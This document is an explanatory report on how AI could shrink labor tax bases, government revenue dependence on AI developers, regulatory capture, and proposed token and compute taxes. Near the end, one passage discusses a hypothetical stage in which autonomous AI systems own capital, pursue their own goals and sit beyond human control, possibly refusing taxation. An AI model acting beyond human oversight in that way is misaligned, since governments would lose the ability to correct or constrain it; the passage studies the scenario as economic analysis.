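# Shrinking Labor Tax Bases and the State's Capacity to Oversee Advanced AI

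## How governments raise revenue and what AI oversight requires

A tax base is the income, spending, property or activity on which a government charges a tax. In most rich countries the largest base is pay for work. Artificial intelligence (AI) could shrink this base by doing work that people now do for wages. Income would then pass from workers to the owners of the AI systems, and governments may collect less tax or collect it from different payers. Some of those payers would be AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Governments also have to oversee these companies because their products can do serious harm, so they would be overseeing companies they partly depend on for revenue.

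### Where the money comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly industrialized countries. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), its members collected taxes worth an average of 34.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) in 2024, the highest on record.

Most of that money comes from four kinds of tax. Personal income tax falls on what people earn from work and investments. Social security contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes, fall on wages, and employers and workers usually share them. Consumption taxes fall on spending and include value-added tax (VAT), sales taxes, excises on goods such as fuel, and customs duties. Corporate income tax falls on company profits.

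The table shows each tax as a percentage of revenue. The first two columns use OECD figures for 2023, the latest year with final data for every member, and cover all levels of government. The last column covers only the US federal government for the first ten months of its 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to July 2026) and uses data from the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

| Tax | OECD average | US, all levels | US federal |
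|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 23.7 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Social security or payroll | 25.5 | 23.5 | 34.0 |
| Consumption, including customs | 31.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Corporate income | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Property, including estates | 5.1 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Countries differ widely in which taxes they rely on. Denmark raises 57 percent of its revenue from personal income tax and almost nothing from social security contributions, while Czechia raises 46 percent from contributions. Corporate tax brings in more than a fifth of revenue in only five of the 38 members: Colombia, Norway, Chile, Mexico and Ireland. The United States has no VAT, and its federal government gets 87 percent of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. American states and localities rely more on sales and property taxes, which is why the two US columns differ so much.

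Governments have recently relied more on taxing work. Personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of the 36 countries with data for 2024, and the OECD (2025) links the rise to higher effective tax rates on labor. The American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the United States. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, individual income tax revenue was $164 billion higher than a year earlier, and payroll tax revenue was $42 billion higher. Total receipts rose by only $139 billion because revenue from all other sources combined fell by $67 billion.

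Labor's share of government revenue is hard to measure because personal income tax is partly a tax on capital. One person's tax return can include a salary, dividends, interest, a gain on shares and the profits of a family business. Estimating labor's share requires dividing the tax between labor and capital, and there is no single right way to do that.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that taxes on labor supplied about three quarters of US federal revenue in 2023. (Anton Korinek, an economist, holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic; Lee Lockwood teaches at the University of Virginia.) Payroll taxes made up about 36 percent of revenue and individual income taxes 49 percent. They attribute roughly a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income, which leaves 39 points for labor and brings its total to 75 percent.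 But they group retirement income with wages. A pension is partly deferred pay and partly investment growth, so counting the growth as capital income would lower labor's share. Share awards are also hard to classify, because US tax law treats them as wages when employees receive them, though their value moves with the employer's share price.

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, an advocacy piece, gives a much lower estimate, putting labor taxes at nearly half of government revenue in developed countries. The two estimates mostly measure different things. The OECD averages for personal income tax and social security contributions add up to 49 percent of revenue, without excluding tax on capital income. Korinek and Lockwood exclude it for the United States by deducting a fifth of income tax. The same deduction lowers the OECD average to about 45 percent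 and gives about 56 percent for all levels of American government combined. The 45 percent is rough because the American fifth may not fit other countries. Neither figure includes the VAT and sales tax that workers pay when they spend their wages, some of which would also be lost if wages fell.

Governments also tend to take more from a dollar of wages than from a dollar of profit. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that the average tax burden on a single worker with an average wage and no children was 35.1 percent of what the employer spent on that worker in 2025. Windfall Trust compares a similar figure with an average statutory corporate tax rate of 20.2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because companies pay the corporate rate only on what remains after deductions, but their shareholders may then pay tax again on dividends and gains.

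*The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US legislature's budget forecaster, provides figures for a rougher check. In 2025, wages and salaries were 42.3 percent of GDP and payroll taxes were 5.8 percent, while domestic corporate profits were 11.3 percent and corporate income tax was 1.5 percent. Payroll taxes therefore took between 13 and 14 cents of each dollar of wages, about the same share as corporate income tax took of profits, and workers also owed income tax.

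### What overseeing an AI developer takes

Overseeing an AI developer means finding out what its systems can do, deciding which risks to accept, and making the company comply. An official might need to know whether a new model would help a novice break into a hospital's network, or whether the company's safeguards hold when someone tries hard to get around them. To judge this for itself, a government needs technical capacity, which means people who can design such tests, computing power to run them, and access to the model and the company's records. Without that capacity, it has to rely on what the developer tells it. It also needs legal authority, since an agency can understand a model thoroughly and still have no power to delay its release.

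Fiscal capacity is a government's ability to raise the revenue it needs. It pays for technical capacity, which takes only a small share of a large country's revenue. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports federal receipts of $5.40 trillion for the year. A hypothetical testing agency with a budget of $500 million would use less than 0.01% of that. Falling revenue could still hurt such an agency, because hiring freezes and general cuts affect small offices too, and because it has to recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more. But if a large government lacks technical capacity, the size of its tax base is not a plausible explanation.

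Fiscal capacity probably matters more when a regulator wants to act. Suppose an agency wants to hold back a profitable model for six months. A government with many sources of revenue can absorb the lost tax. Under revenue dependence, where losing a few taxpayers would seriously damage the budget, the finance ministry would know that the delay would be very expensive for the government.

How serious a revenue loss is depends on which government suffers it. In February 2026, CBO expected $418 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year. The Supreme Court then struck down a large portion of President Trump's tariffs, the Treasury refunded $145 billion, and net tariff income ended the year at about $173 billion, as BNN Bloomberg reports. The gap between forecast and outcome equals about 4.5 percent of federal receipts. The federal government, which was already spending $7.40 trillion a year,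 borrowed the difference. A small country, or an American state that has to balance its budget, would have found a loss that size much harder to cover.

### Rent and capture

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or business in its present use. If a company would keep running an AI service for a profit of $1 billion a year, but earns $5 billion because it has no serious rival, the other $4 billion is rent. Korinek and Lockwood list monopoly profits in AI and datasets that nobody can replicate among the possible sources. Rent appeals to tax designers because a government can tax part of it without driving the activity away, but in practice it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary return on a risky investment.

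Relying on taxes on monopoly rent creates a problem for oversight. The rent lasts only as long as the monopoly, so the government stands to lose revenue from any rule that lets competitors in or makes the dominant product less profitable.

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, rather than from taxing its population. The economist Hossein Mahdavy brought the term into modern use in 1970, writing about Iran. Later writers argued that rulers who don't need tax revenue have less reason to answer to their people, but the evidence from oil states is mixed. Corporate tax from all companies combined supplies an average of 12 percent of revenue in OECD countries, so the typical member is far from being a rentier state that depends on it.

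Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries want and politicians can supply. An industry may want a subsidy, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or help in fixing prices, and it offers votes and money in return. It tends to win because a few producers each gain a lot from a favorable rule and will organize to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little for most of them to organize against it. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads had an interest in keeping trucks small.

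This approach makes capture too easy to find. Many good rules benefit the companies they bind; food safety inspection, for example, helps honest food companies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. An investigator must start with a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The book also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

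The stricter test matters for AI revenue because a treasury can weaken oversight without being lobbied. Suppose finance officials fear for the budget and talk a regulator out of a costly order, though the company never asked them to. The public may be just as badly off as if the company had lobbied, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. Limits on lobbying would not prevent this, though keeping the regulator at a distance from the finance ministry might.

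### The argument in four links

The worry about AI, tax and oversight is a chain of cause and effect:

1. Wages fall as a share of national income.
2. Tax revenue falls, or moves from wages to the profits of AI companies.
3. A few companies come to pay a large part of it.
4. The government oversees those companies less strictly.

Each link can fail separately.

Wages may hold up, since AI could make workers more productive and raise their pay, or create jobs as fast as it removes them. The relevant measure here is the labor share, the part of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital. Korinek and Lockwood note that it has fallen in recent decades and that many economists expect AI to speed the fall. CBO's February forecast shows no such drop. Wages and salaries, the largest piece of labor income, stay at about 42 percent of GDP through 2036, while corporate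 profits slip to 10 percent. The forecast is weak reassurance, given how fast AI has moved since, but it shows that official American budget projections did not include a falling labor share at the start of the year.

A falling labor share would not necessarily reduce tax revenue, because total income might grow enough to make up for lower tax on each dollar, and legislatures can change what they tax. Estimating the size of any loss requires economic models. If wage tax revenue does fall, taxes on AI profits may not replace it. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit. Windfall Trust says that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate taxes in the United States, although it earns less than half of its revenue there. If AI companies follow that pattern, most countries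 would lose wage taxes and gain very little tax from AI companies. Their fiscal capacity would be weaker, but they would have no AI taxpayers to fear losing.

How concentrated the gains from AI will be is also uncertain. Windfall Trust thinks that two to ten dominant companies in each industry could take most future growth. Competition might instead push AI prices down and leave the gains with the many businesses that use it. To supply a tenth of federal receipts through corporate tax, a few AI companies would have to pay $540 billion a year, more than the $452 billion that all corporations paid in fiscal 2025. At the federal rate of 21 percent, they would need about $2.6 trillion of taxable profit, equal to roughly three quarters of all domestic corporate profits in 2025. Dependence on these companies could come sooner through the income tax that their employees and shareholders pay, or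 in a smaller jurisdiction.

The step from dependence to weak oversight is the least obvious of the four. A regulator with its own legal mandate may ignore the budget. A government that needs an industry's money for decades also has a reason to oversee it more strictly, to prevent a disaster that would cut off that money. But elected officials often care more about this year's budget than about a risk that may arrive after they leave office.

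A government may also need things other than money from an AI company. It may want the jobs and fear layoffs in a particular district. Its own offices may run on the company's models, so a dispute could interrupt public services. Its armed forces may rely on the technology, or its leaders may believe that strict rules would give a rival country an advantage. Any of these could soften oversight even if the company paid no tax, and several of them are likely to be present together in the United States. In some places, though, tax revenue and these other needs occur separately. A small country can collect a lot of tax from a company that employs few people there, and a defense ministry can rely on a supplier that pays its taxes abroad. Leniency toward a large taxpayer is therefore poor evidence that revenue caused the leniency, unless something isolates the effect of the tax, such as officials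 who gave the budget as their reason, a change in enforcement that followed a change in receipts, or a comparison with a government that had the jobs and the technology but not the money.

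## What falling wages would do to tax revenue

When income moves from wages to profits, a government loses revenue if it taxes profits more lightly. Growth in total income can make up for the loss. A short formula covers both effects:

R = Y[tL·s + tK(1 − s)]

Here R is tax revenue, Y is national income and s is the labor share, which leaves 1 − s for the owners of capital. tL and tK are the effective tax rates on labor and capital. An effective rate is the tax people or companies actually pay, divided by their income.

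Suppose a government collects 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. With a labor share of 57 percent, it gets $23.55 from every $100 of national income. If the labor share falls to 52 percent, it gets $22.80, about 3 percent less, and national income has to grow by about 3.3 percent to restore revenue. A fall to 21 percent would leave $18.15 per $100. If that fall took ten years, national income would have to grow by about 2.6 percent a year to keep revenue level.

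This government loses 15 cents on every dollar that moves from wages to profits, entirely because it taxes profits at a lower rate. The American gap is hard to measure. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists top federal rates of 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A dollar of profit can be subject to both the corporate tax and the capital gains tax, for a total of almost 40 cents. On paper, then, a company's owners pay about the same rate as a well-paid employee.

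Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the income that AI brings to rich owners of capital, well below the 25.9 percent that households in the top fifth of incomes pay on average. They put the tax rate at 10 percent for new investments that only just cover their cost of funding, and at about 28 percent for returns from existing assets and returns well above funding costs. The 28 percent allows for owners who put off selling their shares or leave them to heirs. An even mix of the two rates gives 19 percent, and they subtract four points for evasion. With 25.9 and 15 percent in the formula, a fall in the labor share from 57 to 52 percent reduces revenue by 2.6 percent.

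The revenue loss also depends on whose wages disappear. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) find that losing highly paid office jobs would reduce federal revenue disproportionately. Losing low-wage jobs could have a small effect because, as Dynan and colleagues note, low-wage workers' average federal income tax rate may be no higher than the rate on capital.

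### Whether growth would cover the loss

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on the use of AI, thinks the danger is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) models US revenue and finds that the labor share would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year for revenue to drop below its starting level. The share would have to keep falling, to about 21 percent, for revenue to stay below that level for ten years. ITIF considers this close to implausible because the labor share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over 73 years.

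ITIF's thresholds match those in the example, but its assumptions differ. It starts from about $4.7 trillion of revenue and subtracts 17 cents, its assumed tax on labor, for each dollar of wages lost. It adds nothing for tax on the profit that replaces those wages, which exaggerates the loss. Its thresholds also imply that GDP grows by about 4.5 percent a year, roughly the American average before subtracting inflation. At that pace, a government with the 30 and 15 percent rates would collect about 20 percent more after ten years, even with a labor share of 21 percent.

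Part of that growth is inflation, which raises the government's costs too. By ITIF's own method, if prices rise by 2 percent a year, revenue would lose purchasing power over the decade with a fall in the labor share to about 36 percent or lower. Spending on pensions and health care also tends to rise with the economy. A government that needs revenue to keep pace with GDP is worse off after any fall in the labor share. On ITIF's figures, a ten-point fall would reduce revenue by 1.7 percent of GDP every year, slightly more than the federal corporate income tax raised in 2025.

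Public spending also accounts for most of the change in federal debt in the more detailed forecasts. In the mildest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth outside farming, and all incomes rise in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than CBO projects by 39 percent of GDP. Only 2 of those 39 points come from extra revenue, while 30 come from programs that grow more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security raises existing pensions with prices rather than wages. The rest reflects the effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall behind GDP, since defense and most smaller programs have kept pace with it for decades.

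Their most disruptive scenario has twice the extra productivity growth, 6 percent fewer workers, and all of the gains going to rich owners of capital. Debt is then lower by 49 percent of GDP. If labor and capital shared the gains, it would be lower by 94 percent of GDP, so the lighter tax on capital removes almost half of the potential reduction. CBO expects debt to climb from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Subtracting 94 points would leave debt at 81 percent, below its present level, while subtracting 49 would leave it at 126 percent, above that level. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, take this as a reason to worry about the debt first and to tax capital income more effectively, whatever effect AI has.

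For the next few years, the United States seems more likely to see a smaller gain in tax revenue than an outright loss. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) quotes an estimate from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if the labor share stayed at its 2026 level. But according to Fortune (2026), the Budget Lab found that AI could fully reverse the rise in the national debt only if the government declined to help workers displaced by AI.

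Other countries have a harder problem, because many of the companies that earn the new profits are American. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a Windfall Trust analysis by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Over ten years, total revenue is roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15 percent under the least favorable. After paying for modest support for displaced workers, the country is up to 28 percent worse off. The analysis gives two reasons for lost revenue besides the lower tax rate on capital. Foreign companies may book the profits where the country cannot tax them, and consumers may receive the gains as cheaper or free services, which generate little taxable income.

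The table uses the formula to illustrate how much foreign profits matter for tax revenue. It again assumes that the government taxes labor at 30 percent and capital at 15 percent. The last two columns assume that all the income workers lose goes to foreign companies that pay no tax in the country.

| Labor share | Revenue per $100, profits taxed at home | Growth needed | Revenue per $100, new profits untaxed | Growth needed |
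|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | $23.55 | none | $23.55 | none |
| 52% | $22.80 | 3.3% once | $22.05 | 6.8% once |
| 21% | $18.15 | 2.6% a year for ten years | $12.75 | 6.3% a year for ten years |

Few rich countries grow by 6.3 percent a year. ITIF accepts that the location of the gains matters. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a column for a South Korean newspaper, it expects a minimal fiscal impact on most economies if domestic companies and consumers keep most of the productivity gains. That assumption is reasonable for the United States but doubtful for a country that rents its AI from American companies.

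Even at home, the profits may not appear. Price and Suresh compare AI that monopolists own with AI that anyone can use at roughly the cost of running it. Under monopoly, most of the lost wages become profit, and the United States would have to roughly double its corporate tax rate to tax that profit as heavily as it taxes labor. With cheap AI, competition could lower both prices and profits. People might be better off because their money would buy more, even as the government collected fewer tax dollars and still owed the same debt. Only the monopoly case would make the government depend on a few AI companies.

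### The labor share and office jobs so far

The American labor share is at a record low by the most widely quoted measure, which covers the nonfarm business sector and so leaves out government and farms. It fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), from a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960 (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The share has continued to fall since the spring, and in the third quarter it was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

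ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) takes its 57 percent labor share from a different data series, so the share has not already dropped most of the way to ITIF's 52 percent. Still, a yearly fall of 1.6 percent is far faster than the 0.1 percent that ITIF treats as normal. Ten years at that rate would take a 57 percent share down to about 48.5 percent. With tax rates of 30 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income, the government would then collect about 5 percent less from each dollar of national income. Ordinary growth would easily cover that loss unless spending grew as well.

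Another measure is pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income that production generates. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 with a share below half.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, disputes that workers are losing ground. It finds that labor's share of income, after taxes and depreciation (the wear and aging of equipment), was still close to its long-run average of 69 percent. Cato published this in June, before the latest figures came out. Its measure is arguably better for judging whether owners are getting richer at workers' expense, because money spent replacing old computers isn't available to anyone as income. But the finding is less reassuring about tax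 revenue. Companies deduct depreciation from their profits, so a dollar that moves from wages to replacing equipment may yield even less tax than one that moves to profit.

Most of the long decline can't be due to AI. The Bureau's measure was mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 on, so at least nine of the 13 points lost since 1960 were gone before companies had today's AI systems. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the fall to 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. ITIF argues that the income labor lost went largely to housing and to the self-employed, which would also mean that automation explains little of the decline.

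The recent acceleration is harder to explain. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, partly attributes rising productivity to AI adoption while workers' share shrinks. Neither estimates AI's contribution. The AI boom could also lower the labor share without replacing anyone, since chip makers and cloud companies earn very large profits with relatively few employees.

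An early effect would show up in office work, where the evidence is mixed. Companies have hired fewer junior workers in jobs where AI is most useful, but many of those jobs can also be done from home, which could also explain the decline. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* describes a study that tested both explanations together and found that remote work predicted the decline much better than exposure to AI did. Other papers find that AI's apparent effect barely weakens after controlling for remote work. Layoffs don't help much in settling this. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Find Profitable Corporations Paid Little or No Federal Income Tax* reports that Amazon announced about 30,000 layoffs between the fall of 2025 and March 2026, but a company may cut staff because it hired too many people or wants the money for data centers.

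AI may therefore have contributed to the last percentage point or so of the decline and to weak junior hiring. Nobody has yet shown that it has noticeably reduced the tax base.

### What AI companies pay now

If wages shrink, taxing the profits of AI companies is an obvious way to replace the lost revenue, but those companies currently pay little corporate income tax.

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both ran at a loss through 2025, as they spent heavily on computing power and research. A company that loses money owes no corporate income tax, and US law lets it use the loss to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in later years. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of past losses makes its first profit, of $10 billion. It can offset $8 billion of that and pay 21 percent on the remaining $2 billion, which cuts its tax from $2.1 billion to $420 million. Corporate tax revenue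 could therefore lag well behind a developer's success, though its employees pay tax on their wages from the start.

The large technology companies that build data centers are very profitable, but they can deduct much of the cost of building them. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that wants Congress to close corporate tax breaks, compares what companies paid with what they would owe at the full rate. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) covers five technology companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The technology companies' tax breaks totaled $75 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion for the chip designer Nvidia. The table shows the other four technology companies, with profits and tax rates from ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*.

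| Company | US profit ($ billion) | Federal tax rate paid | Tax breaks ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 7.9% | 18.4 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4% | 18.7 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.4% | 17.4 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 3.6% | 13.7 |

Together these four companies paid about $18 billion in corporate tax on $414 billion of profit. That tax was roughly a third of one percent of a year's federal receipts. At the full 21 percent rate they would have paid about $87 billion, still under 2 percent of receipts. The corporate tax they pay is therefore not the source of any influence they have in Washington.

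Depreciation rules explain much of the low bill, especially at Microsoft, where they saved $12 billion. Normally a company deducts the cost of equipment over several years. A 2025 law lets it deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment in the first year. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and spreads the deductions evenly over five years, it saves $420 million of tax a year. If it deducts everything at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterward. The total is the same, so the rule mainly delays the tax, which is like a loan from the government. But a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing the tax. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax laws for Congress, expected the rule to reduce federal receipts by $362.7 billion from 2025 to 2034.

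ITEP's $75 billion total includes items that have little to do with AI, such as a deduction for overseas sales. It also includes the deduction for stock awards, but employees typically owe income tax on those awards, so the Treasury recovers some of that money. The total fairly measures how far these companies' tax bills fall below what they would owe at the headline rate, but it overstates what the government would gain by removing the breaks. If the building boom slows, the companies' depreciation deductions will shrink and their tax payments should rise.

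### Taxing spending first and AI capital later

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax if machines eventually do almost all paid work. In their Stage 1, people earn much less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption.

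Higher taxes on wages would not solve the problem in Stage 1. People work less when taxes take more of their pay, which limits how much revenue any rate can raise. In the model, the most a government can collect from wages, as a share of output, is s/(1 + εs), where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from about 44 percent of output when the labor share is 57 percent to about 19 percent when it is 21 percent, and it approaches zero as the labor share does.

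A consumption tax avoids this limit because it taxes money when people spend it, whether that money came from a job, a dividend or a sale of shares. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to taxing both at 20 percent.

They prefer a consumption tax to a tax on ordinary investment returns because it discourages saving less. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it at 5 percent for 20 years and end up with $265. A 25 percent consumption tax cuts what the money buys by a fifth in both cases, so waiting is as attractive as before. A 30 percent tax on the yearly return leaves the $100 untouched but reduces the $265 to $199. People then have less reason to save, and the economy ends up with less capital. The exception is economic rent, which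 they would tax heavily wherever officials can identify it.

Consumption taxes have their own limits. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all of its present tax revenue, and a high rate gives people a strong reason to evade the tax. They also pair the tax with an equal cash payment to everyone. Without that payment, the tax would fall most heavily on households that spend all they earn. If governments can't raise consumption taxes high enough, they can supplement them with taxes on investment returns.

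A consumption tax spreads the burden over millions of households, so the government does not have to depend for revenue on a few AI developers that it also oversees. The model leaves out this advantage. A VAT also applies where the customer lives, which helps a country whose AI suppliers book their profits elsewhere.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but considers this a modest change, since most rich countries already have a VAT. He worries more about displaced workers and about whether the public will accept the economic system as legitimate. He thinks taxing the owners of AI could be worth some lost investment if it persuades everyone else that the system is fair. That argument seems strong when a few people are becoming extremely rich while others lose their careers.

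Stage 2 removes the consumption tax's advantage. An AI company might earn $100 billion, spend all of it on chips, power plants and more AI systems, and employ almost nobody, leaving few wages to tax. If it could deduct its investments at once, it would have no taxable profit. If it also paid no dividends and its owners already had everything they wanted to buy, little of the money would go to consumer spending. The company could grow very large while paying no income tax and generating little or no consumption tax. First-year depreciation already lets companies postpone tax this way on a smaller scale, though today's companies still have employees and shareholders who spend.

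Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then have to tax AI capital directly, and they treat the choice of rate as an "optimal harvesting" problem. In their model an AI system owns all the capital. Each year it uses part of its output for its own goals, the government takes a fraction τ of what is left for people to consume, and the system reinvests the remainder. A higher τ gives people more this year but leaves less capital to grow. The model assumes that an equal percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing. The best rate is then the one that maximizes

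ln τ + [β/(1 − β)]·ln(1 − τ)

where β is the weight people give to next year compared with this year. The maximum is at τ = 1 − β. If people value next year's consumption at 96 percent of this year's, the rate is 4 percent, however productive the AI is.

A 4 percent tax takes a large share of the year's gain because it falls on the capital as well as the gain. If $100 billion of capital has grown to $120 billion after the AI system's own spending, the government takes $4.8 billion, almost a quarter of the gain, and the other $115.2 billion keeps growing. A 20 percent rate would raise $24 billion in the first year, but the capital would then shrink by 4 percent a year, and from the tenth year the lower rate would raise more. Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent instead when they use a different but standard assumption about how people trade present for future consumption.

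The calculation assumes that the government can collect the tax. Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow people to tax them, which the model does not explain. Officials would need to find the systems' assets, value them and force the systems to pay, so a government that could no longer oversee advanced AI would probably lose this revenue too.

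## Taxes on AI tokens, computing power and company revenue

Korinek and Lockwood would leave taxes on AI capital mainly for a later stage, but several members of Congress want to tax the AI industry now. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans that range from a tax on AI tokens to a tax on data centers' energy use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more, including a fee on data centers' water use and a tax on layoffs.

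These taxes are appealing partly because they would raise money from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which owe no corporate income tax while they make losses. A developer with $10 billion of sales and $12 billion of costs would still owe $300 million under a 3 percent tax on sales.

### The token tax bill in Congress

A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, and AI developers usually charge business customers by the token. A token tax applies to the tokens a model processes or produces for customers. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would create one. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on August 6, 2026, with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to two House committees. It has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress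 ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, the tax would cover certain companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run), sell access to them or modify them. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

Each company would pay either a percentage of the market value of the tokens it processed or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and from certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue. In an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that using both calculations would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token.

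For most companies this would in effect be a tax on revenue. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at market prices would owe $200 million under the token method or $300 million under the revenue method. It would owe the token-based amount only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, perhaps because it gave many of them away.

Both rates rise when unemployment passes 5 percent under a measure called U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, quotes the computer scientist Serena Booth, who argues that the tax will raise little if AI turns out not to replace millions of jobs. But the trigger depends only on how many people are out of work, so an ordinary recession would also raise both rates, when AI companies' customers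 would probably be cutting back.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. The jobs would have to be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

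Casar's office also expects the tax to save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automation. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, makes a similar case for taxing tokens and robots. At the starting rates, the tax would offset little of that advantage. An employer pays about $4,600 in payroll tax on a worker's $60,000 salary. If the employer replaced that worker with $20,000 of AI services, the new tax would add at most $600.

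### How auditors would count tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a different token tax and a system for enforcing it. The tax would be a percentage added to the price, so a 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens would come to 10 cents. It would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above a certain revenue. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so Greece could tax tokens sold to a user in Greece even if an American data center produced them.

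The cloud company that runs the developer's model would check the developer's figures and report the tax to the government. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use and whether they are training a model or serving users. Irwin and colleagues propose that these companies also keep token records and try up to three kinds of audit, moving to a more intrusive one only when the easier one fails.

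The cloud company would first compare the developer's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so a developer can report the split with the lowest count. Before answering, many models also generate reasoning tokens that the auditor can't see. A developer could also sell access to an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. Possible remedies include watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output that reveal its source, and methods that estimate the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer.

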